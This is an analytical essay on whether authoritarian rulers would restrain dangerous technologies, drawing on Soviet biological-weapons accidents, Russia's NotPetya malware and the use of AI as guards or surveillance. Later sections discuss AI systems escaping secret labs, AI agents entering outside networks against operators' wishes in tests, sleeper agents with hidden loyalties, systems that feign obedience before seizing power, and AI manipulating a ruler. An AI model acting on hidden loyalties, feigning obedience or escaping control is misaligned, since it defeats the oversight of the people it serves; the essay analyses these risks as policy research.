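Alibek knew Biopreparat's plants well, but he often learned about military decisions second-hand, and other accounts contradict him. He writes that another general had replaced Smirnov as head of the army's programme by February 1981, whereas Zilinskas says Smirnov stayed until 1985. Alibek also recalls a 1988 meeting about putting germs on multi-warhead SS-18 missiles and says nobody had considered this before, but Davis says missiles with multiple plague warheads were ready before 1985.

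Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history is more reliable because it compares many interviews, memoirs and press reports. But it is not based on the programme's archives, which remain secret. The officers who ran the programme have not discussed it openly, except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most of the history's information came from Biopreparat scientists, so where it agrees with Alibek, it does not always confirm his account independently. Zilinskas also makes mistakes. His 2016 paper dates the Aralsk outbreak to 1972 and gives five deaths, although the Soviet report he had helped to publish dates it to 1971 and gives three deaths.

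The basic facts do not depend on Alibek's account. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had continued for about 20 years in breach of the Convention, and ordered it to close. He had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. But the Ministry of Defence kept its biological institutes closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

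The timing also suggests that the accidents did little to end the programme, and that political change and foreign pressure mattered more. Tucker and Zilinskas put its peak between 1985 and 1988, at least six years after the Sverdlovsk leak. Mikhail Gorbachev then began to scale it back. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected and told British officials about the programme. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later.

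### Building a weapon without using it

A ruler who decides never to use a biological weapon can still start an epidemic by developing one. Ustinov's death resulted from research, the Sverdlovsk leak from production, and the Aralsk outbreak probably from a test. Fear of blowback may have helped keep the Soviet Union from using smallpox, but it did not keep the country from risking an accidental release.

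Soviet leaders had little reason to think that such an escape would cost them power. Brezhnev stayed in office until he died in 1982. In the model described earlier, if biological weapons raised a leader's chance of keeping power from 96 to 97 per cent, and a leak would cut it to 95, he would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of a leak. Secrecy made such risks easier to take because it limited the political damage from an accident without making one less likely. A larger smallpox outbreak might have been impossible to hide, but the authorities contained the one at Aralsk.

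As with germ weapons, an AI system could endanger a government that never deployed it. The government might refuse to let a dangerous system run its army or power grid, but still train, test and use it inside a secret laboratory, from which it could escape. Governments would also find it harder to avoid using the system internally than to leave smallpox in a freezer, because an AI system, unlike a germ weapon, is useful only when it is running.

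A serious loss of control over AI could threaten a ruler much more than the deaths in Sverdlovsk threatened Brezhnev, so he might be more careful. But early accidents may be small enough for him to survive and conceal. If he then followed the Soviet example, he would move the work to a more secret site, improve the safety equipment and build a more powerful system. A remote site would offer less protection than Stepnogorsk did, because software that reaches the internet can spread as easily from there as from a city.

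## Did the damage NotPetya did in Russia discourage further attacks?

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread around the world within hours and damaged companies in Russia itself. It is the best-documented case of a self-spreading weapon harming the authoritarian state that launched it. If fear of harming themselves restrains such governments, Russia's later attacks should show some sign of restraint.

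### How it spread

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file their taxes. Hackers broke into a poorly maintained server belonging to the program's maker and hid malicious code in the program's updates. The code gave the hackers access to companies that installed the updates.

NotPetya then spread from computer to computer without human help, using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked that April. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but many companies had not installed the fix. Even computers with the fix could be infected, because NotPetya could use passwords it had collected from an unprotected one. It encrypted each computer's data and demanded $300 in Bitcoin, but not even the hackers could undo the encryption.

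*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that NotPetya left Ukraine mainly through multinational companies, which had connected their Ukrainian branches to their own networks, so an infection in Kyiv could reach headquarters. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The American drug company Merck could not fill some vaccine orders. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. In Russia, the victims included the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the country's largest bank, Sberbank. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers of eight large companies hit by NotPetya lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times what those companies lost themselves.

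Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, according to DW, and the British and American governments did the same in February 2018. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whose hackers researchers call Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* names four of the six as developers of NotPetya. None of the officers has stood trial. The Kremlin called the accusation groundless and pointed out that Russian companies were among the victims.

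### Accident or indifference?

Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, concluded that the hackers had underestimated how far NotPetya could spread and that it "went out of control". Lennart Maschmeyer agrees in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), and thinks it very unlikely that the hackers could have predicted its path through hundreds of thousands of computers after only six months of preparation. Crosignani and colleagues also describe the wider spread as inadvertent, although they studied its economic effects, not the hackers' intentions.

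But the hackers knew a lot about whom they would hit. Fry and Rebo (2020) report in *Summary*, a digest of the American indictment, that the hackers designed NotPetya to spread through connected networks. They had also used M.E.Doc to collect the official registration numbers of the companies they had infected, so they could have identified the Ukrainian branches of foreign firms. Two of the officers celebrated after the attack, but they may have been pleased with the damage in Ukraine rather than the wider spread.

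Sandworm's officers had also had two warnings before NotPetya. In May 2017 North Korea released WannaCry, another self-spreading program that used EternalBlue, and it hit Russia hard. That same month Sandworm sent a smaller piece of malware, XData, through M.E.Doc. In one day's count that Maschmeyer cites, 91 per cent of XData's victims were in Ukraine and about 3 per cent were in Russia. Officers who followed the results would have known that their malware could reach Russian computers.

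Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware used against Iran, shows that NotPetya's designers could have limited the harm. Stuxnet spread to more than 100,000 computers in India, Indonesia and elsewhere. But *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* (Rovner 2017) notes that it was designed to check whether it had reached its target, to prevent damage to other machines. Its designers therefore kept much of their control over what it did, even after they lost control of where it spread. NotPetya made no such check. It need not have been difficult to protect Russian computers in particular. Russian-speaking criminal gangs have long programmed their ransomware to skip computers set to Russian, since the Russian police mostly leave them alone if they attack only foreigners.

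Some analysts think the GRU wanted to frighten foreign companies away from Ukraine. That could explain the damage to Maersk and Merck, but not to Rosneft. In *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018), the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the GRU was "even prepared to damage Russian companies and Russian citizens". Most plausibly, the hackers wanted to do as much damage in Ukraine as they could, expected some of it to spread beyond the country and did little to prevent this. How far it spread may still have surprised them.

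North Korea took a smaller risk with WannaCry than Russia did with NotPetya, because very few computers in North Korea were connected to the internet. The danger a government faces from its own malware depends on how much its country relies on the systems the malware attacks.

### What it cost Russia

Tom Johansmeyer tried to put a figure on Russia's losses in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, an American research group. He estimates that NotPetya cost Russia roughly $245 million, compared with up to $560 million in Ukraine and about $10 billion worldwide. Few Russian victims disclosed their losses, so he worked from Western ones:

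1. He estimated the number of Russian victims. The security company Group-IB had counted 80 victims in Russia and Ukraine together. He assigned 75 per cent of them to Ukraine, which left 20 in Russia, twice as many as he could name.

2. He took a rate of loss from two Western companies. NotPetya cost Maersk about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, and Merck about 0.65 per cent after insurance payments. At those rates, Rosneft and Sberbank would have lost between $880 million and $1.4 billion in total.

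3. He reduced this, because Rosneft kept its oil flowing and Sberbank's main business also continued. He took 20 per cent of the lower figure, or about $180 million.

4. He added the other victims. Four large companies accounted for 73.5 per cent of the losses he could trace worldwide. Assuming that Rosneft and Sberbank accounted for the same share of Russia's losses, he divided $180 million by 0.735 to get $245 million. That leaves about $3.6 million for each of the other 18 companies.

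He makes a mistake in the first step, because ESET's 75 per cent is Ukraine's share of all infections, not of those in Ukraine and Russia alone. This does not change the total, since the number of victims affects only how he divides the last $65 million. Some of his other figures are also uncertain. He puts FedEx's loss at $1 billion, while Crosignani and colleagues report $400 million. Using their figure would raise his estimate for Russia only to about $258 million.

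The 20 per cent figure matters far more, and he has no evidence for it. He admits that any fraction would seem arbitrary and argues only that this one is probably too high. As a check, he triples the final estimate to $735 million. That is still 0.047 per cent of Russia's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2017, well below the 0.2 per cent that some insurance scholars treat as the minimum for a serious economic event.

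If we leave out the 20 per cent reduction altogether and start from the higher figure of $1.4 billion, Russia's loss comes to about $1.9 billion, or 0.12 per cent of GDP. That is almost certainly too high, since Russia reportedly lost $1.85 billion to all cyber attacks that year, including WannaCry. So his conclusion that the Russian economy easily absorbed the damage holds, even though his estimate depends on an arbitrary number.

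Johansmeyer is a reinsurance broker in Bermuda, who helps insurance companies pass on some of their own risks, and he is writing a doctorate on cyber insurance. He knows how insurers add up losses from a disaster. But a low estimate suits the market he works in, which may grow faster if investors think they can bear large cyber losses, and it supports his argument that governments worry too much about their cyber operations harming bystanders or themselves.

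By Maschmeyer's figures, Russia suffered about 2.5 per cent of the worldwide damage. He puts Ukraine's loss at about 0.5 per cent of its GDP, some thirty times Russia's loss as a share of GDP. GDP is an imperfect guide to political danger, because an attack that did little financial damage but stopped people from withdrawing their money could cause more unrest than a costlier one on a shipping company. But the Russian victims kept operating, and there is no sign that the damage weakened Vladimir Putin's hold on power. In the earlier model's terms, his chance of staying in power after losing control (*v*) was almost the same as if NotPetya had stayed in Ukraine.

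The United States placed sanctions on the GRU and its leaders in March 2018, partly because of NotPetya, though Johansmeyer writes that the victims outside Russia and Ukraine made no meaningful visible response. In a short article for the Modern War Institute, Maschmeyer argues that these sanctions reduced what Russia gained from the attack. If the sanctions discouraged further attacks, that would be evidence that Russia feared punishment rather than blowback.

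### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer thinks malware like NotPetya escapes because hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control off against one another. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is both how many targets it affects and how badly it affects each one. Control is the hackers' command of the systems they have entered and of what happens there.

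Hackers work inside systems that they do not own and only partly understand, and they have to stay hidden until they strike. If they hurry, they have less time to study the systems and are more likely to make mistakes. If they attack many targets at once, more can go wrong. If they want tight control, they have to prepare for longer or settle for less damage. Increasing speed, damage or control therefore tends to reduce the other two, and increasing two of them greatly reduces the third.

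He tested this on five Russian operations in Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disabled computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people for six hours | Engineers switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv for 75 minutes | An error by the hackers prevented lasting damage |
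| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to about 65 countries |
| Bad Rabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | Little lasting damage |

NotPetya was quick to prepare and did enormous damage, but the hackers lost control of it. Bad Rabbit used much of the same code but took twice as long to prepare, stayed under better control and achieved little. The comparison fits Maschmeyer's theory well. The 2016 attack fits less well, since it took the longest to prepare and had the shortest effect. He attributes this to the hackers' ambitious goal of damaging the equipment itself. But with three variables and only five cases, the theory could fit many different results.

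If the trade-off is real, rulers will have the least control over a powerful weapon when they need it quickly. A ruler whose position is collapsing is the most likely to be in a hurry, so there is less reason to rely on a frightened ruler to be careful.

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that the trade-offs Maschmeyer describes exist. But he thinks they also apply to ordinary military operations, and that hackers have to balance a fourth quality, secrecy, against the others. He also argues that Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach thousands of organisations at once and relies on evidence from relatively peaceful years. By the time Healey wrote, Russia had invaded Ukraine and, in his view, was worried about regime failure, so it might take bigger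 risks than before.

Healey suggested that a state might destroy the internet to hurt a rival or preserve a regime. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that larger attacks carry a larger risk of losing control, however desperate the government is, and asks how destroying the internet would hurt the rival without hurting the attacker just as much, or help a regime survive.

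His second question is stronger. NotPetya hurt Ukraine far more than Russia, so the harm need not be equal. But a ruler who is losing a war or facing a coup has little reason to gamble on wrecking foreign companies' computers, because he gains little from it. Russia has been fighting its full-scale war for more than four years without releasing another NotPetya, which supports Maschmeyer's view so far. A powerful AI system could tempt a desperate ruler more, because it might help him win the war or find the plotters.

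The two also disagree about how AI will affect hacking. Healey expects it to favour attackers because few organisations can afford AI defences. Maschmeyer accepts that it might give hackers better control over large operations, for example by mapping networks for them, but expects it to help defenders detect hackers too. Both treat AI as a tool that stays where its users put it, and neither discusses a system that enters outside networks against its operators' wishes, as AI agents have since done during tests.

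### What Russia did next

Sandworm released Bad Rabbit on 24 October 2017, less than four months after NotPetya. The hackers seem to have learned from the earlier attack. Victims could now recover their data if they obtained the key, and the malware reached most of them only after they clicked on a fake software update.

ESET found that 65 per cent of Bad Rabbit's victims were in Russia, whereas 75 per cent of NotPetya's had been in Ukraine. The UK government says Bad Rabbit disrupted organisations including Russia's central bank, two Russian media outlets, the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport. ESET also found that the hackers had already entered the networks of important Ukrainian targets by another route, and suggested that the fake update that spread Bad Rabbit was a decoy. Ukraine's cyber police did blame criminals at first.

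If ESET is right, the GRU may have been content to damage Russian companies because it made the attack look less like Russia's work. The Kremlin had already cited Russian victims when it denied responsibility for NotPetya. Limited harm at home can help a government deny an attack, which is the reverse of what the argument from blowback predicts. The changes to Bad Rabbit are also weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because Maschmeyer dates the start of its development to about September 2016, long before NotPetya escaped.

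The GRU does not seem to have punished the people responsible either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, two officers who wrote parts of NotPetya and celebrated the attack, also worked on Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted thousands of computers supporting the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In October 2019 their unit attacked Georgia, defacing about 15,000 websites.

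Sandworm apparently stopped destructive attacks on Ukraine after Bad Rabbit and went back to spying. This pause is the best evidence of restraint in the years after NotPetya. Maschmeyer, writing in 2021, took it as a sign that the attacks had gained Russia little. The pause did not last. On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

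Viasat's customers outside Ukraine suffered because they shared a service with the Ukrainian army. The hackers sent harmful commands to the modems through the network's own management system rather than releasing a program that spread by itself, so only the network's customers were affected. The GRU had again accepted harm to bystanders in other countries, but Russia was not exposed to that harm.

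During the war Russian hackers have used many data-destroying programs, called wipers. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, finds that the hackers have mostly attacked civilian services and gained little by it. In December 2023 the GRU knocked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, offline. The attack jeopardised the GRU's longstanding access to the company's network, and Kyivstar restored service within days. Wilde suspects that the GRU needed to be seen contributing to the war. In January 2024 another attack cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv in sub-zero weather, according to LevelBlue's *The Russia-Ukraine Cyber War Part 3*. Both attacks seriously harmed the people who depended on these services, but neither came close to NotPetya's worldwide spread.

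Sandworm continued its attacks in 2025, using two wipers against a Ukrainian university in April and later targeting government, energy, logistics and grain organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Russian Hackers Impersonate ESET In Phishing Attacks Targeting Ukraine*. ESET's head of threat research told Intelligent Tech Channels that the group had distributed one wiper, ZEROLOT, through the system that victims used to manage their own computers. Such a system can reach every computer in an organisation but normally cannot control those outside it.

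On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a NATO member, along with a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplied almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks as destructive and analyses two data-wiping programs. CERT Polska reported in 2026 that a later investigation had found a second heat and power plant was also affected. The team blamed a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, whereas ESET and the American company Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The hackers chose their targets instead of releasing a worm to find them.

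### Is blowback the reason?

Russian attacks since 2017 have spread less beyond their targets than NotPetya did. Fear of further damage at home may have contributed, but the Bad Rabbit attack that followed NotPetya is evidence against this. It hit mostly Russian victims, whereas a government that regretted the harm to Rosneft and Sberbank would have protected Russian computers first.

There are simpler explanations for the lack of further attacks like NotPetya. NotPetya depended on an unusual opportunity, because the leak of EternalBlue only two months earlier had given hackers a very powerful way to move between networks. Many organisations have since fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The GRU's needs have also changed. In a war it wants to disrupt particular targets at particular times, and it often already has access to the networks it wants to attack. A worm could alert the victims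 too early or destroy computers the GRU is spying on.

The GRU may also have feared foreign retaliation. It might reasonably have worried that crippling American hospitals again would draw the United States further into the war. The attack on Poland suggests that this fear has limits, although damaging a few dozen sites in one NATO country is much less provocative than disabling companies across the alliance. Russian decision-making is too secret for outsiders to know how much each reason mattered.

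None of these explanations depends on Putin having feared for his position. The GRU also gave up very little by containing its wipers, since a program that destroys one power company's data does not need to reach anyone else's. A regime would usually give up more by limiting an AI system, because the limits would also make the system less useful. The GRU's care with its wipers is therefore weak evidence that a regime would accept tight limits on AI.

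## Does AI threaten a ruler's hold on power, or secure it?

Germ weapons and malware do little to protect a ruler from generals who want to remove him. A capable AI system might protect him, but it might also become a greater threat to his power than any general. The wish to stay in power can therefore give him reason to deploy AI as well as reason to avoid it.

### The danger from the ruler's own side

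A ruler cannot govern without armed men to protect him, and those men can also depose him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election, and was able to determine how 303 of the rest lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
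|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 per cent |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 per cent |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 per cent |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 per cent |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 per cent |

Svolik counts every removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so his 205 coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The table covers only leaders who fell, so it shows where the danger comes from but not how great it is. Goemans's estimate of a 14 per cent risk of irregular removal within five years is a better guide to its size.

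Soldiers can also decide whether a popular uprising succeeds. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania ordered his forces to disperse the crowds in Bucharest. As the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was a prisoner.

Coup-proofing can reduce these dangers, but usually at the cost in competence that Brown and colleagues described. Simply spending more on the security forces may not reduce them at all. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model a ruler who gives his security service a budget but cannot see how much of it the officers steal. Whatever they spend on protection raises the regime's chance of survival. They keep what they steal, but lose a fraction *γ* of it if the regime falls. The amount they choose to spend on protection is

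*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*)

or nothing, if the formula gives a negative number. *B* is the budget and *α* is the service's competence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even officers who would lose everything with the regime (*γ* = 1) steal half the budget, because otherwise they would have nothing of their own to protect.

Suppose the service is fully competent. If the officers would lose everything when the ruler fell, he does best to give them 50 per cent of his wealth, and 25 per cent goes on protection. If they could keep a fifth of what they stole, perhaps in foreign bank accounts, he does best to give them 62.5 per cent. He then pays more but is less safe, because only about 19 per cent goes on protection.

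By the same formulas, a force that stole nothing would give the ruler twice the chance of survival he would have even with officers who depended on him completely. Dragu and Gieczewski do not discuss AI, and the survival chances in these examples are unrealistically low. But the comparison suggests why a ruler might want guards that have no use for money.

### Obedience in East Germany, 1989

East Germany is a common example of a regime whose forces disobeyed it. In Dragu and Gieczewski's account, taken from a history by Koehler, Party leader Erich Honecker and state security minister Erich Mielke ordered mass arrests on 8 October 1989, but local offices of the Stasi, the secret police, ignored the order.

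Mielke's written order of that day was more cautious. The online Stasi archive, the Stasi Mediathek, lists it as *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen* ("Mielke's instruction on firmly suppressing all actions against the East German regime"). According to the archive's summary, he told his officers to be ready to break up gatherings and to prepare to arrest known suspects at short notice "if necessary".

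Wolfgang Schwanitz, a former deputy of Mielke's, insisted in the German journal Zwie-Gespräch (1995) that nobody had ordered the Stasi to start its plan for isolating opponents, or even to prepare to start it. He had an obvious interest in denying this, and Mielke's instruction to prepare arrests casts some doubt on his claim that nobody ordered preparations. But there is no good evidence of an order to carry out the arrests, so the local offices probably did not disobey one.

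Honecker's forces failed him in other ways. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Local officials had planned to break up the march by force, but the crowd's size made this very risky, and they wanted explicit backing from Berlin. They did not get it, partly because Egon Krenz, the Party secretary responsible for security, was busy with the effort to replace Honecker. The march went ahead, and eight days later the Politburo removed Honecker with Mielke's support.

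When angry citizens occupied many Stasi offices in December, officers disobeyed orders to defend the buildings no matter what. They made no serious attempt to do so anywhere.

An obedient force of machines might have broken up the Leipzig march even if no one else had agreed to share responsibility. It is less clear that the machines would have saved Honecker, because Krenz or Mielke might have controlled them.

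### Could an AI make the ruler its puppet?

Harari, interviewed in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, also points to the danger from subordinates, who he says could always overthrow Roman emperors and Soviet leaders or turn them into puppets. In his view, a modern autocrat who gives an AI too much power creates a subordinate that could do the same and is more capable than the autocrat.

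Harari thinks an AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a highly centralised system it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

The comparison is most convincing for a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one leader, rather than a party or an army, makes the main decisions. It is less convincing where a committee can overrule the leader or compare what its members have heard. Harari also gives dictators a reason to take the risk. He thinks the Soviet Union suffered because officials at the centre could not analyse all the information they received, and that AI could do this much better. But a system that decides what information the ruler sees is also well placed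 to manipulate him.

A ruler who follows an AI's advice without realising that it is steering him may also keep his office. In the earlier model, his chance of staying in power after losing control, *v*, could then be high. Harari's warning should worry a ruler who wants to make the decisions himself, but it may not deter one who mainly wants to stay in office for life.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, an article on AI and the law, Veitch (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely heavily on threats, but no government can jail an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. The agent could also copy itself or move abroad. The government could not count on the agent's loyalty to the nation or the Party either, because an AI agent can only imitate loyalty. Veitch adds that automation could leave many citizens unemployed and angry at the regime.

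Veitch is right that punishment works differently on an AI than on a general, who has to consider what will happen to him and his family if his coup fails. But fear of punishment did not prevent the 205 successful coups in Svolik's data, and Khrushchev's colleagues also feigned loyalty until they removed him. An AI's operators can also retrain or delete it, provided that they notice its disobedience in time and still control the computers it runs on. Veitch shows that a ruler would lack his usual remedies against a rebellious AI, but not that an AI is more likely than a general to rebel.

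### Guards that cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could end a ruler's dependence on his subordinates. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to shoot, resign or go on strike. If AI systems could do all their work and obeyed only the ruler, he would no longer need anyone's consent. A coup leader could even replace the allies who helped him take power.

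The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. In April 2025 Forethought considered such AI far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Replacing soldiers would also require much better robots, so a ruler could use AI for propaganda, censorship and administration sooner than he could use it to replace his guards.

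Forethought expects pressure to deploy such systems quickly. In one of its scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders. Forethought is mainly concerned here with democracies. In a dictatorship, the law would be less of an obstacle, and a ruler could openly demand personal obedience.

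But he would also have to worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its owner while covertly serving somebody else. The people who control its training could build in such a loyalty, and researchers have already made experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. If AI systems design their own successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on until it reached military systems. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies doing this, but officials or foreign governments might try it too.

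A dictator may replace thousands of soldiers with AI guards so that he doesn't have to trust the soldiers, but he still has to trust the few people who train and update the machines, since they could build in a secret loyalty. If every robot runs the same software, a single hidden loyalty could turn his whole guard against him at once, whereas human plotters have to recruit one another and risk betrayal.

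A ruler could try to coup-proof his AI by buying it from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends to democratic governments. Like a divided army, the AI might then be less competent, because some of the systems would be second-best and the different systems might work badly together. A guard strong enough to defeat any coup might also be able to carry one out. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

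Forethought does not assume that developers will learn to control AI. A ruler might unknowingly rely on systems that only pretended to obey, and his coup could succeed at first, before the systems took power themselves. Forethought thinks anyone is less likely to use AI that is obviously disobedient. Fear of losing power would therefore stop a ruler only from arming a system he distrusted, and it could push him to arm a dangerous one that he wrongly trusted.

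### Watching the public and watching the generals

A ruler can also use AI to find his enemies without giving the AI weapons. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI helps in some settings, such as recognising a known suspect or filtering predictable messages. They doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents from a whole population.

A system of this kind estimates how dangerous each person is, and somebody has to decide how high the estimate must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may turn them against the regime, while raising it misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

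Suppose a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly and scans a million, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. But a more accurate system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms.

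Their other objections are harder to answer with better technology. People who know what the system looks for use coded language or leave their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data to look competent or vigilant. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

Distorted information was a problem for rulers long before AI. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had enormous powers but did not adequately predict the revolution of 1989. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) attributes this partly to beliefs the Stasi shared with the ruling party, and finds that the Stasi's distorted picture of society encouraged the party to resist reform. An AI trained on reports like the Stasi's could easily reproduce their mistakes.

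Iran's government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras could not stop the mass protests of January 2026. In their account, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime still depended on people who were willing to shoot, despite its AI surveillance.

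A smaller share of the suspects would be innocent if a ruler used AI to watch his own elite. Among 1,000 senior officers, ten of whom are plotting a coup, the same 99 per cent accurate system would flag about ten plotters and ten loyal officers. A ruthless ruler might dismiss all twenty. Plotters would try to hide, and the dismissals might anger other officers. Still, insiders are the main danger to most dictators, so AI surveillance could make these rulers much safer even if it worked badly on the public.

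This use of AI needs little autonomy, since a person can check each name before anyone acts. But when there are millions of people to watch, these checks slow the system down. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that letting the system act by itself makes it fast again but makes its errors more damaging. A ruler facing a sudden uprising would have the strongest reason to remove the checks.

### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

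When the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, it had to decide how much to leave to a machine. The system, also known as the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as partially automatic and intended to launch intercontinental missiles if an attack had killed the leaders in the Kremlin.

According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions, including heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity. In the usual account, the automatic part of the system assessed whether an attack had taken place and whether the leaders could still give orders, but it did not launch the missiles by itself. If the leaders could not give orders, authority to retaliate passed to one man in a hidden bunker, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation.

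Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, but senior officials rejected it as too dangerous. They had good reason to fear a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came.

Most of the evidence about Perimeter comes from the memories of former officials and designers, who disagree. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear weapons, revealed the first details in 1993. *The Dead Hand* reports that in later declassified interviews some officials doubted that the system was reliable or had ever been fully deployed, while other testimony suggested that it might have been fully automatic. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's rocket forces, has said that it still works and has been improved,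 according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. The Soviet version probably left the final decision to a human, but outsiders cannot be sure of this or of how the present version works.

Yarynich and another veteran of the project, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew his country could retaliate even after his death would have less reason to launch at the first unclear warning. Although people who built such a weapon might prefer a peaceful explanation for it, this one would help explain why the government kept Perimeter secret, since a secret system could not deter the Americans.

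If the usual account is right, Soviet leaders accepted the risk that an officer would refuse to launch in order to avoid the risk that a machine would launch by mistake. Perimeter mattered only once they were dead or cut off, so an officer's refusal could hardly have threatened their hold on power, whereas a mistaken launch could have killed them. A ruler choosing a palace guard has much more to fear from human disobedience, so Perimeter is only weak evidence that he would insist on keeping humans in the guard.

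### Which rulers would want AI guards?

A ruler who wants to stay in power has reason to use AI he believes will obey him and to avoid AI he expects to escape his control. If he is unsure whether he can control a system, the risk he accepts depends on how much he fears the people it would replace.

Goemans's and Svolik's figures allow a rough estimate, although they cover different periods and define removal differently. An ordinary autocrat has about an 86 per cent chance of avoiding irregular removal over five years. If insiders pose about two-thirds of the danger and AI guards could eliminate that share, his chance would rise to about 95 per cent. Losing control of armed machines would probably end his rule, so under the earlier model he would accept up to about a 10 per cent risk of losing control. An autocrat who had seized power in a coup would accept about 15 per cent.

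Svolik distinguishes rulers whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them from established autocrats, such as Saddam Hussein or Stalin in his later years, whose allies no longer can. On the same figures, a ruler who faces no danger from insiders already has about a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years. Robot soldiers that never refused to fire on a crowd might add three percentage points, so he would accept only about a 3 per cent risk of losing control of them. Harari's argument also applies most strongly to him, because nobody around him could overrule a decision that an AI had manipulated him into making.

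The rulers with the strongest motive to acquire AI guards may find it hardest to get them. In Svolik's theory, the only effective check on a dictator who wants more power is his allies' threat to replace him. Generals who saw him building an AI force that could make them unnecessary would have reason to remove him before it was ready. They could therefore delay the deployment of a dangerous AI even if they feared only the dictator and not the AI itself.

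A dictator might get around this by introducing AI in small steps and justifying each one as necessary to keep up with foreign armies. Svolik argues that a few dictators become almost impossible to remove in a similar way, through a series of power grabs that succeed because their allies are never sure enough that a rebellion would work.

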